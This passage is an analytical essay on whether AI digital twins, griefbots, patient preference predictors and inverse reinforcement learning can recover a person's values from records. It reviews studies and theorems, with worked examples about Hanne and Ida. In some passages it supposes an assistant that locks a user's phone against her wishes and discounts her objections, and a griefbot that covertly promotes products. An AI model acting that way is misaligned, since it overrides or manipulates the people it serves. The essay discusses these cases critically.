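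The length of the interviews mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This fits Gwern's view that more of the same material soon adds little. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but not the person's way of talking, lowered accuracy only to 68.7%. A twin can therefore reproduce many of someone's opinions without a record of how they talk.

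The researchers estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. In one example, a participant says they are enrolled in school, and the model infers that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. This inference is sensible, but it is about the person's circumstances rather than their values. A high score on a broad survey reflects a mix of both kinds of inference.

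The games are closer to a test of values, because they made people choose between money for themselves and money for others. The interviews didn't help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given interviews and survey answers were wrong by 0.29 on average, about the same as twins given only demographic facts (0.27) and no better than guessing the average choice every time (0.28). The participants themselves were consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between their two sets of choices.

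Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may bring out the values people express but not show how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake. Hanne's twin might describe her generosity in terms she would accept but wrongly predict how much she would give. The models also tended to choose the amounts that would earn them the most, so the failure may come partly from how they play games rather than from what the interviews left out.

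### Predicting one value from others

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested values more directly. They turned answers from the World Values Survey, which covers people in more than 70 countries, into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of one person's statements, then had to pick that person's statement on each of 39 other questions.

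In the easier version, which grouped the answers into broad positions such as "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| Most popular statement worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most popular statement among people with similar answers | 73.7% |
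| Small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost nine points when it had the statements, so it did use them. But it would have been slightly more accurate if it had ignored the person and picked whatever was most popular worldwide. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that newer models would do better.

One of the methods in the last two rows needs no language model. It finds the people whose known answers most resemble Hanne's and predicts her missing answer by taking a vote of theirs. This works because people's values form patterns. For example, someone who attends religious services every week probably also believes in life after death. The method is weakest where Hanne differs from the people she otherwise resembles. If most working mothers with her views would move to the coast, it predicts that she will too, regardless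 of what her father's therapist says.

### How much of a twin comes from its person

Much of the research on digital twins uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances, which took almost two and a half hours. The last session repeated 88 of the questions, and people's agreement with their earlier answers was 81.7%. The twins reached 71.7%, which is 87.7% of that benchmark (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026). This resembles Park and colleagues' result, and the same caution applies.

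Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and had their twins answer the same questions. They measured accuracy as

1 − (difference between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

so a twin that answers 6 where its person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

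| What the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about personality and preferences were 0.002 more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation rose to 0.197, so the twins had learned something about how people differ, but that is a low correlation. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Other models and settings raised it to 0.232 at best.

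The twins' mistakes also followed a pattern. Their answers showed more trust in others, more belief that others are fair, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare than the answers of the people they modelled. The twins were less accurate on questions where one answer looks better than another, and seem to have favoured the better-looking one. A diary has the same bias when its writer flatters themselves, but here the model adds it. A twin of someone deeply suspicious may give answers that are too trusting, and a twin of Hanne may answer that family comes first whether or not it does for her.

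Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be accurate and still miss the person. They divide each answer into parts. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they support a tax for flood defences, and Hanne answers 78:

| Part of the answer | Hanne |
|---|---|
| Average answer to this question | 50 |
| Her tendency to give higher or lower answers in general | +3 |
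| Her particular view of this question | +20 |
| Chance variation on the day | +5 |

A twin that answers 50 for everybody gets the average right but captures nothing specific to Hanne. It would still score well over many people and questions, because most answers aren't far from the average. Ahn and colleagues compared the average answer with a language model's predictions in four datasets, and the average was more accurate in all of them, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the average was calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which the models hadn't seen.

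They then subtracted the average from both the people's answers and the twins' answers, and measured how well the twins predicted what remained. The correlations ranged from about 0.14 to 0.33. Chance variation limits how high they can go, but the researchers could estimate that limit because people in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice. About 61% of the variation in how people differ from the average was stable. Nearly all of that stable part was each person's views on particular questions, the +20 in the example. The twins recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

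Values belong mostly to this part of an answer, since it is where Hanne departs from other people.

More data about a person doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis by Florès in which twins given 500 of a person's answers had an accuracy of 0.757, slightly below the 0.765 of twins given only demographic facts. The twins were also easier to predict from a few facts than the people were. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with text. When models predicted people's personality scores from their writing, many predictions stayed close to what the models would have guessed for anyone, though GPT-4 did better on some traits. Training on people's answers didn't help either in the two cases that Ahn and colleagues could check. In one of them, the twins' answers became almost as varied as people's, but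 the variation matched the right people less well than before.

These results look much worse than Park and colleagues' latest figures, but the questions were different. Many of the Twin-2K-500 questions come from experiments on reasoning and bias, and a twin can avoid a bias its person shows without misjudging that person's values. On questions about which policies people support, Ahn and colleagues found that the twins recovered about a quarter of people's particular views, compared with less than 1% on the other questions. Park and colleagues mostly asked about social attitudes, after interviews that covered similar topics, and used a newer model. The studies suggest that a twin is most useful for questions close to what its person has already discussed, so a record of Hanne's political opinions would help little with a decision about her father.

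### Sounding like someone

People who know someone can judge a copy by talking with it, which no questionnaire can capture. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chat system from ten years of one author's messages. In each round of their game, a friend or colleague chatted with two hidden players and guessed which was the author. The judges chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the hidden players were the system and another friend, both posing as the author, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

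Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss, so the study doesn't show whether the system fooled people. Its conversations also had little to do with the author's values. The players had up to ten minutes for tasks such as planning how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions. In an earlier round of games with only human players, the judges relied on writing style, signs of personality and facts about the person's life.

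How convincing a simulation seems depends heavily on who judges it. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), which used another volunteer's private messages, five strangers found some simulated replies at least as plausible as the real ones, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Brunet (2026) explains in *Identity from the Outside* that a system can resemble a human being very well without resembling any particular one.

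Using the same volunteer's messages, Wellyanto and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to fit a person's text, was better at the volunteer's everyday style, while systems that looked up relevant old messages were better at personal opinions and preferences. The version of Hanne that her sister found most convincing might therefore not be the one that made the best decisions for her. Style also complicated the ratings in Yun and colleagues' study, where people judged how much a chatbot's answers were "like me".

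### How developers build a griefbot

A griefbot has to convince the people who knew its subject best, and its developers have three main ways to make it convincing.

The simplest method is retrieval. The person records stories and answers while alive, and the software finds the recording that best fits a question. HereAfter AI sells a service like this, in which relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. A bot that only plays recordings can play a misleading one, but it can't attribute an opinion to someone who never expressed it. It also has no recording to play on a subject the person didn't discuss.

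With prompting, someone gives a general language model a description of the person and some samples of their writing, and instructs it to continue in the same manner. Project December became widely known after people used it to talk to simulations of dead partners and relatives. A few messages can be enough to produce a recognisable voice, but the model fills in everything else from what it has learned about people in general.

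Fine-tuning needs more text. After Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a chatbot company, used thousands of his text messages to train a bot that replied as he might have. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by fine-tuning a model for style and letting it search the person's messages for facts.

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) uses the term "generative ghosts," from researchers Meredith Morris and Jed Brubaker, for systems that produce new content from a dead person's data and sometimes take actions. By July 2026, startups were building such simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Demand may be limited. In *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’*, Beauchemin (2026) reports that most Canadians surveyed said they would not use one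 to cope with losing their partner.

The step from playing recordings to generating new sentences matters most for values. Suppose Hanne's father records the story of how he met her mother. When a bot plays it back, we know he told it. But if the bot generates a sentence saying he would have been happy for Hanne to move to the coast, that sentence may combine his voice, her description of him and what fathers usually say.

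### What mourners can and can't check

Mourners can recognise a dead relative's jokes, pet names and way of scolding. They can also judge whether talking to the bot helps them, and some evidence suggests that it can. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reports positive results from a study of people who interacted with simulations of their dead, by Jack Manning, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder. But a bot can be comforting without being accurate. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, describes a small study in which emotional fit seemed to make a bot feel real, even when it got facts wrong.

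Mourners also shape the griefbots they judge. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people who had used these bots. The users chose what to put into the bot, kept adjusting it as they talked to it, and filled its gaps from their own imagination. The result was an idealised figure that mixed real memories with what they hoped for. Over time, some memories the bots had invented became hard to tell from real ones.

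SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a woman who showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother. The simulation replied that the day had been windy and that the girl had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck instead of wearing it. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the simulation had made it up. The philosopher Helena Ward calls such effects "mnemonic distortion".

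Mourners may be unable to check a bot's claims about the past, and its claims about what the dead person would have wanted are even harder to check. Suppose Hanne and her sister each build a bot of their father after his death. Hanne corrects hers when it sounds too stern, and her sister corrects hers when it sounds too soft. After a year, Hanne's bot tells her to sell his house and move to the coast, while her sister's tells her that he would have wanted the house to stay in the family. Each daughter finds her bot convincing. Their corrections are good evidence of how each of them remembers him, but neither bot's answer is independent evidence of what he valued.

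A developer could test a griefbot on decisions the person made while alive, by keeping those decisions out of the training data. A bot that failed would deserve little trust. Even if it passed, it could still be wrong about what the person would have wanted in a situation that arose only after they died.

He would also have kept changing. Brunet argues that the best copy of a person is one that "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". A researcher could test this for a living person by following both person and copy for five years, but when the person is dead, there is nothing to compare the bot with. In Morris and Brubaker's account, designers choose whether a ghost stays fixed at the date of death or continues to develop. A fixed ghost may give Hanne her father's opinion from before her children changed schools. A developing one may form new opinions,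 but nobody can say whether he would have formed the same ones.

Families and executors often have to guess what a dead person would have wanted. When Hanne guesses what her father would have wanted, she knows that she is guessing and that her sister may guess differently, but she could easily mistake a bot's guess in his voice for his opinion. Morris and Brubaker distinguish bots that speak as the dead person from bots that speak about them. A bot of the second kind could tell Hanne that her father had twice objected to selling family property and had never discussed the coast, which she could check against his letters.

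Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, imagine a bot that keeps a dead person's manner but not her values. A woman talks to a free bot of her grandmother, which later starts to recommend a food delivery service in the grandmother's voice. The woman knew her grandmother's views on cooking, so she notices that the real grandmother would never have suggested it. She might not notice if the company influenced the bot's advice on something the two had never discussed, such as how to invest an inheritance. The paper also distinguishes the person whose data the bot uses from the person who talks to it, because the two may want different things and the dead person can't complain.

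### Predicting a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative which treatments the patient would accept. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of these judgements. Patients who could still speak for themselves answered questions about hypothetical illnesses, and their relatives or other surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

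Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writing and other records, such as past treatment decisions, so that doctors could ask it what the patient would choose. This could help because a frightened son may confuse what his mother wants with what he wants for her, and some patients have no relatives to ask.

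An earlier version of the idea would have predicted a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age and sex. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) objected that this treats someone on the basis of bare statistics about similar people, which courts are reluctant to do when deciding whether someone is guilty. Earp and colleagues think a personalised model largely meets this kind of objection, because it would rely on the patient's own words.

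The research on twins gives a reason to doubt that. Peng and colleagues' twins were given hundreds of each person's answers and were hardly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. A predictor could likewise be given thousands of a patient's emails and still answer much as it would for any woman of 70, while citing her emails as the reason. Doctors would need to know how often its answer changed when it was given somebody else's emails. They would also need to compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer, because 68% accuracy means little, for surrogates or software, without that comparison.

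Another objection is that even an accurate prediction isn't a decision. Some patients care more about who decides than about getting the treatment they would have picked. If Hanne would want her sister to choose for her, knowing that her sister might choose wrongly, then using a predictor to overrule her sister would go against that wish, even if it identified the treatment Hanne would have picked.

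A large advantage of a patient preference predictor over a griefbot is that its subject can test it in advance. Hanne could answer forty questions about imaginary illnesses while she is well, see how many the predictor gets right, and read the reasons it gives. She could then correct it, restrict it to the kinds of decision it handles well, or refuse to let anyone use it. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suggest using similar models this way for people who can still respond. The model would point out values in someone's past and present writing, including ones that have shifted, and that person would consider whether to keep them.

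Even a predictor that passed Hanne's test would have learned how a healthy woman imagines being ill. Healthy people's forecasts of illness tend to be too gloomy, and a serious illness can also change what people care about. Suppose her father wrote, years before his stroke, that he would not want doctors to keep him alive if he could no longer talk properly. Given all his letters, a predictor would reasonably predict that he would refuse treatment after a second stroke. But he now spends his Sunday afternoons practising the word "physiotherapist" and reads whole menus out loud. If Hanne asked him and gave him time to answer, he might well say he wants the treatment.

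## Could a complete and honest record still leave a person's values undetermined?

A record can mislead because the writer forgot things, flattered themselves, wrongly predicted what they would enjoy or, like Hanne's father, has changed since. Suppose a record had none of these faults, covered everything a person had done and written up to this morning, and contained only sincere sentences. A system would still have to infer the person's values from their actions and words, and the record alone doesn't determine how to do that.

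Take Hanne's sister, Ida, who lives alone. She scrolls through short videos from ten until one every night and gets up at seven. She has given an assistant access to her phone and asked it to make her evenings better.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The standard way to infer goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. If someone regularly drives an extra ten minutes to avoid a motorway, the method infers that avoiding it is worth at least ten minutes to them.

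This can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But the method has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals, usually that they choose the best option apart from random errors. That is reasonable for drivers, who soon notice a bad route, but much less reasonable for Ida at half past midnight.

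Even a perfect planner's behaviour fits more than one reward function. Someone who always goes to bed at ten may like being in bed or may only want to feel rested the next day. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that an observer can't detect a reward that a person gains on entering a situation and loses again on leaving it. A change of circumstances can sometimes help. In a hotel room beside a noisy lift, going to bed no longer brings rest, so the two motives may lead to different behaviour.

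### Three explanations of one log

The ambiguity is worse if the observer doesn't know how well the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including good judgement, biases and lapses:

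planner(reward function) = behaviour

The log contains only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Ida's evenings have at least three explanations:

| What Ida values | How she plans | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | Well | Better videos and no interruptions |
| Sleep | Badly | A phone that locks at half past ten |
| Neither | Not at all; she acts from habit | Nothing, because no evening is better for her than another |

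More detail in the log doesn't separate the three explanations. On six nights she closed the app at eleven and opened it again ten minutes later. If she values scrolling, she may have been making tea. If she values sleep, she may have tried to stop and failed. If scrolling is a habit, something may have interrupted it before the sight of the phone started it again. One night the battery died and she was asleep by a quarter past ten. She may have had nothing better to do, been free of temptation, or lacked the cue that starts the habit.

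Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a complete record of a person's behaviour can always leave their values undetermined. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function altogether. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any lifelog contains. So more recording can't solve the problem, and neither can watching the person in a new setting, such as a hotel.

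The possible harm is large. If we make no assumptions about the planner, then whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the record makes its loss at least half the worst loss any assistant could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether choosing the simplest explanation would also work for inferring a person's values. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

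Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Ida does has 1,000 lines. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour become such a program once we add a line applying the planner to the reward function, so together they can't be much shorter than 1,000 lines. But some absurd explanations are barely longer. "She wants nothing and does exactly this" needs only one or two extra lines, as does "She wants to do exactly this, and does it", which treats even her lapses as what she wanted. A sensible explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour and also specify which parts of it are mistakes and how large they are.

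Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. Another of their results doesn't depend on that argument. If an explanation fits the record, so does its exact reverse, which takes about two extra minus signs to write. Hanne may love her father and help him sensibly, or she may wish him harm and plan so perversely that she does the opposite of what she wants every Sunday, and the programs for these two explanations are almost equally long.

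We dismiss the second explanation of Hanne because of what we already believe about people, and those beliefs aren't in her records. They help less with Ida, since many people enjoy scrolling and many wish they did less of it.

### Does a diary break the tie?

Suppose Ida also keeps a diary, and on four nights in a month she writes, "One o'clock again. I wish I'd gone to sleep." Writing is behaviour too, and the same three explanations can account for these entries. If she values sleep, she means what she writes. If she values scrolling, she may be recording a moment's regret that poorly reflects how she ranks the evening as a whole. If she acts from habit, the sentence may be part of the habit, like saying "I must be off" and then staying another hour. In all three cases she sincerely believes what she writes, but people can be wrong about their own reasons.

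To use the sentence as evidence, a system therefore needs a model of when people mean what they write. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one that treats actions, corrections and statements alike. In each case the person chooses from a set of options, and they are more likely to choose an option if it has a higher reward:

probability of an option = exp(β × its reward) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

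The number β measures how closely a person's choices follow their reward function. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the option with the highest reward. For a statement, the options are the things the person could have said, and a sentence's reward is the average reward of the outcomes that fit it. This lets the system learn from what people don't say. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but it can infer that the person wants something else, because otherwise they would have told it to stand still.

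Suppose an early night is worth 2 points more to Ida than a night of scrolling, her β is 1, and she can write either that she would rather sleep or that she would rather scroll. There is then an 88% chance that she writes that she would rather sleep. If scrolling is worth 2 points more instead, the chance is 12%. A sentence saying she would rather sleep therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers sleep by about 7.4.

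However, each night of scrolling is also a choice, and by the same formula it divides those odds by 7.4. If β is the same for words and actions, thirty nights easily outweigh four sentences. They balance only if

4 × β for words = 30 × β for nights

which requires her words to follow her reward function 7.5 times as closely as her nights do. A system that assumes a higher ratio concludes that she prefers sleep, and one that assumes a lower ratio concludes that she prefers scrolling. Her phone and her diary can show how consistent she is in each, but not which of the two follows her values.

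The calculation also treats every night as separate evidence, as Jeon and colleagues do when they combine several signals. But if one habit produced all thirty nights, they should count for little more than one. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

A complete record might include Ida's brain as well. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player called Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. She makes the same move either way, but the calculation in her head would be different. Someone who could read that calculation could tell which it was if they knew which part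 stood for her chance of winning, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain as a programmer labels the parts of a program.

### Building in a known bias

If a system can't infer the planner from the data, it might be able to take one from psychology. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and inferred their preferences and biases together. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that treats each cigarette as a considered choice would predict the next one correctly but be wrong about what the smoker values.

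The main bias in their models is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that:

value now = full value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose that scrolling is worth 6 to Ida and feeling rested the next morning is worth 10, that k is 1, and that we count delays in half-days:

| | Scrolling tonight | Feeling rested tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| At ten in the morning | 6 ÷ 2 = 3.0 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 |
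| At ten at night | 6 ÷ 1 = 6.0 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5.0 |

In the morning Ida plans an early night, and at night she scrolls on her phone. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee this change, from sophisticated people, who do. If Ida were sophisticated, she would leave her phone in the car. That would be good evidence that she values sleep, because someone who simply enjoyed scrolling would have little reason to leave it there.

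They tested the approach on a simulated walker choosing where to eat. In three episodes, the walker ended up at a doughnut shop twice and once took a long way round to a vegetarian café, avoiding the doughnuts. A model without temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The result shows that the model and the judges both found the case ambiguous, and that neither just counted visits. It doesn't show that they share an insight into the walker, because with a margin of error of 7 points, the judges could have been evenly split.

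The model assumes that the undiscounted values, 10 and 6, are what Ida really cares about, and that the pull she feels at ten at night is the error. But her evenings may be the best part of her day, and she may make her morning resolutions only because she has read that adults need eight hours of sleep. In that case, an assistant that locked her phone would take away what she values. It could also dismiss her complaints as more temptation, so it would have trouble discovering its mistake.

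The model's details also have to be right. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for the standard models, even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a very wrong reward function. Suppose a reward function gives Ida 90 points for going to bed and takes away 100 points an hour later. If she counts a point an hour away as 0.9 points now, the two cancel and she acts as if neither existed. An assistant that assumes 0.91 would calculate that she loses a point by going to bed. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, she would still ignore them, but the assistant would calculate a loss of 1,000 points.

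That is a worst case, and no real person is likely to have such a strange reward function. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of the person's biases reduced the error. Bias models can therefore still help, but the theorem shows that a nearly correct model of the person doesn't guarantee that the inferred values will be nearly correct.

### People who are learning, and people who see what they expect

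In a theoretical paper, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the person's choices get close to the best option on average over time. The observer can then find the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can reliably recover how much better it is than the others, because a viewer who has settled on thrillers will watch them whether they like them slightly more than comedies or far more.

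A learning system can infer how strong a person's preference is if the person keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Under the formula from Jeon and colleagues, with β at 1, someone who chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% likes thrillers about 1 point more than comedies. Ida's assistant needs to know the strength of her preferences to decide how much scrolling an hour of sleep is worth. If she scrolled every night, the assistant could learn very little about this from her log, even if it knew that she was choosing well.

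Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell that someone is misjudging their own experience. Suppose 40% of Ida's evenings online are good and the rest are dull, but she mistakes half of the dull ones for good ones. She then experiences 70% of them as good (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). Someone who judges their evenings correctly, and for whom 70% really are good, would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove this for people who choose repeatedly among several options and learn from the results. In their simulations, every method they tried for distinguishing the two people using only their choices was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

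An observer who also saw how each choice turned out could tell them apart. Ida's assistant would therefore do better if it knew which evenings were actually good. The obvious way to find out is to ask Ida, but her answer would contain the same misjudgement.

The observer can also intervene. Biechy and colleagues simulated people with confirmation bias, who dismiss bad results more readily the surer they are that an option is good. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person keeps choosing it. This separated the two groups after 16 to 27 rounds. For Ida, it would mean filling her phone with dull videos for at least two weeks. Biechy and colleagues think that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, and that systems should never fabricate results. The test also can't reveal anything about some fixed biases, and researchers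 don't yet know which test would work for one like Ida's in this example.

A system can sometimes make predictions without choosing an explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible when an observer is unsure how an agent understands the world. All three explanations of Ida's log predict that she will be on her phone at eleven tonight, but they differ on whether locking the phone would help.

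### What people assume about one another

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. If someone pushes at a door marked "pull", everyone who sees it concludes that they want to get in and have misread the sign, not that they enjoy pushing doors. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include views about what is reasonable to want. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

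A system could borrow these assumptions by asking people to judge examples. This would work where the judges agree and the person in question is like the people they have in mind. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If Ida's assistant had learned from people who think an evening alone with a phone is wasted, it would treat her evenings as a failure of planning, whatever she thought of them.

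Language models offer an easier way to get the same assumptions, since they have learned from a great deal of writing in which people explain themselves and one another. A language model given Ida's log is unlikely to suggest that she wants nothing, or that she wants to be tired. It will probably suggest that she has trouble stopping, because people often write about late-night scrolling that way. This is an advantage over a system that starts without such assumptions, and it is presumably why systems that infer motives from screenshots work as well as they do.

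But the assumption comes from other people's writing, not from Ida's record. She may treasure three hours in which nobody needs anything from her, and think they are worth being tired for. With that assumption, the model would interpret "I wish I'd gone to sleep" as regret even if she was only grumbling. The system that treated a man's cooking as a threat to his research made a similar mistake.

### The pantry that buys bigger bags

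*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they limit themselves to buying a few small bags. When the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner would pay little or nothing to keep it.

Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem, meaning one in which the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure. A submarine commander using sonar has the same kind of problem. The commander wants to know what is nearby but has only the times at which echoes return. Interpreting those times requires physics, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Just as more echoes would be useless without the physics, more behavioural data would be useless without a psychological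 theory that connects behaviour to what people want.

One proposed approach starts from the fact that people do some things more automatically than others. An audit of Facebook found that its feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued those friends' posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, putting people under time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed had learned from quick clicks that didn't match what users wanted on reflection.

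Ida's assistant could make a similar comparison. Watching the next video takes no decision, but saving a recipe or sending a clip to Hanne does. If she watches arguments between strangers to the end but never saves or sends one, her viewing time is a poor guide to whether she values them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) adds another sign to look for. It models users with inconsistent preferences, who spend more and more time on a platform as it becomes harder to resist, then abruptly quit. If Ida deleted the app one morning, a simple love of scrolling would be hard to reconcile with that, but the assistant would get this evidence only after she had quit.

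The comparison helps only if the more deliberate choice is closer to what the person values. Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, but deliberation has its own errors. The students who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster ended up less satisfied with it. Even a person's most careful choices retain some bias. A system would have to estimate what they would choose without it, and psychologists mostly lack mathematical models precise enough for that. Kleinberg et al. reply that partial success is still useful. A pantry that could estimate someone's preference for vegetables with confidence, but not their preference for Doritos, would still be an improvement. But they admit in a note that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)".

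### Is there an answer to find?

That note raises a different doubt from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which is about what follows from a record. Ida may know that she would rather sleep, even though no log or diary could prove it without further assumptions. If so, there is a fact about her values, and the only problem is how to find it.

Assumptions about human psychology make it much easier to infer a person's values, as the bias models show, but the inference is then only as reliable as the assumptions. Two systems with the same complete record but different assumptions about temptation could each reach, with certainty, opposite conclusions about whether to lock the person's phone.

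Neither the theorem nor the weakness of any particular assumption implies that Ida has no settled ranking of sleep and scrolling to discover. The evidence for that further claim is that people often construct preferences when asked for them, and that even their judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note. They also describe research by Slovic and Tversky in which people sometimes changed their minds about which choices were rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

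But unstable answers don't prove that a person has no underlying value to find. A bathroom scale can give different readings even when a person's weight hasn't changed. We would need to see how the answers change as conditions improve. Suppose Ida thinks about how to spend her evenings on several weekends, when she is rested and has the relevant information. If she moves towards the same conclusion wherever she starts, it is reasonable to say that she valued that all along. But she might choose early nights if she starts by thinking about her health, and choose to keep her evenings if she starts by thinking about how little of the day is her own. If she would stand by either conclusion after hearing the case for the other, her values hadn't settled the question beforehand, and even a perfect record of her life until then couldn't have contained the answer.

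Her values are probably settled on some questions but not others. She would put the phone down at once to drive her father to hospital, however the question was worded. She may have no settled view on whether an hour to herself at midnight is worth an hour of sleep.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest that algorithms could act as "thought partners" that bring people closer to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. This approach is more promising for open questions than inferring an answer from old behaviour, because it doesn't assume that the answer already exists. It also gives the partner a lot of influence. If Ida could reach two different equilibria, the one she reaches may depend on which consideration her assistant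 mentions first. An assistant that locked her phone would have even more influence, because after a few months of early nights she might sincerely say she values sleep.

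## How can a system combine records that disagree and let the person correct it?

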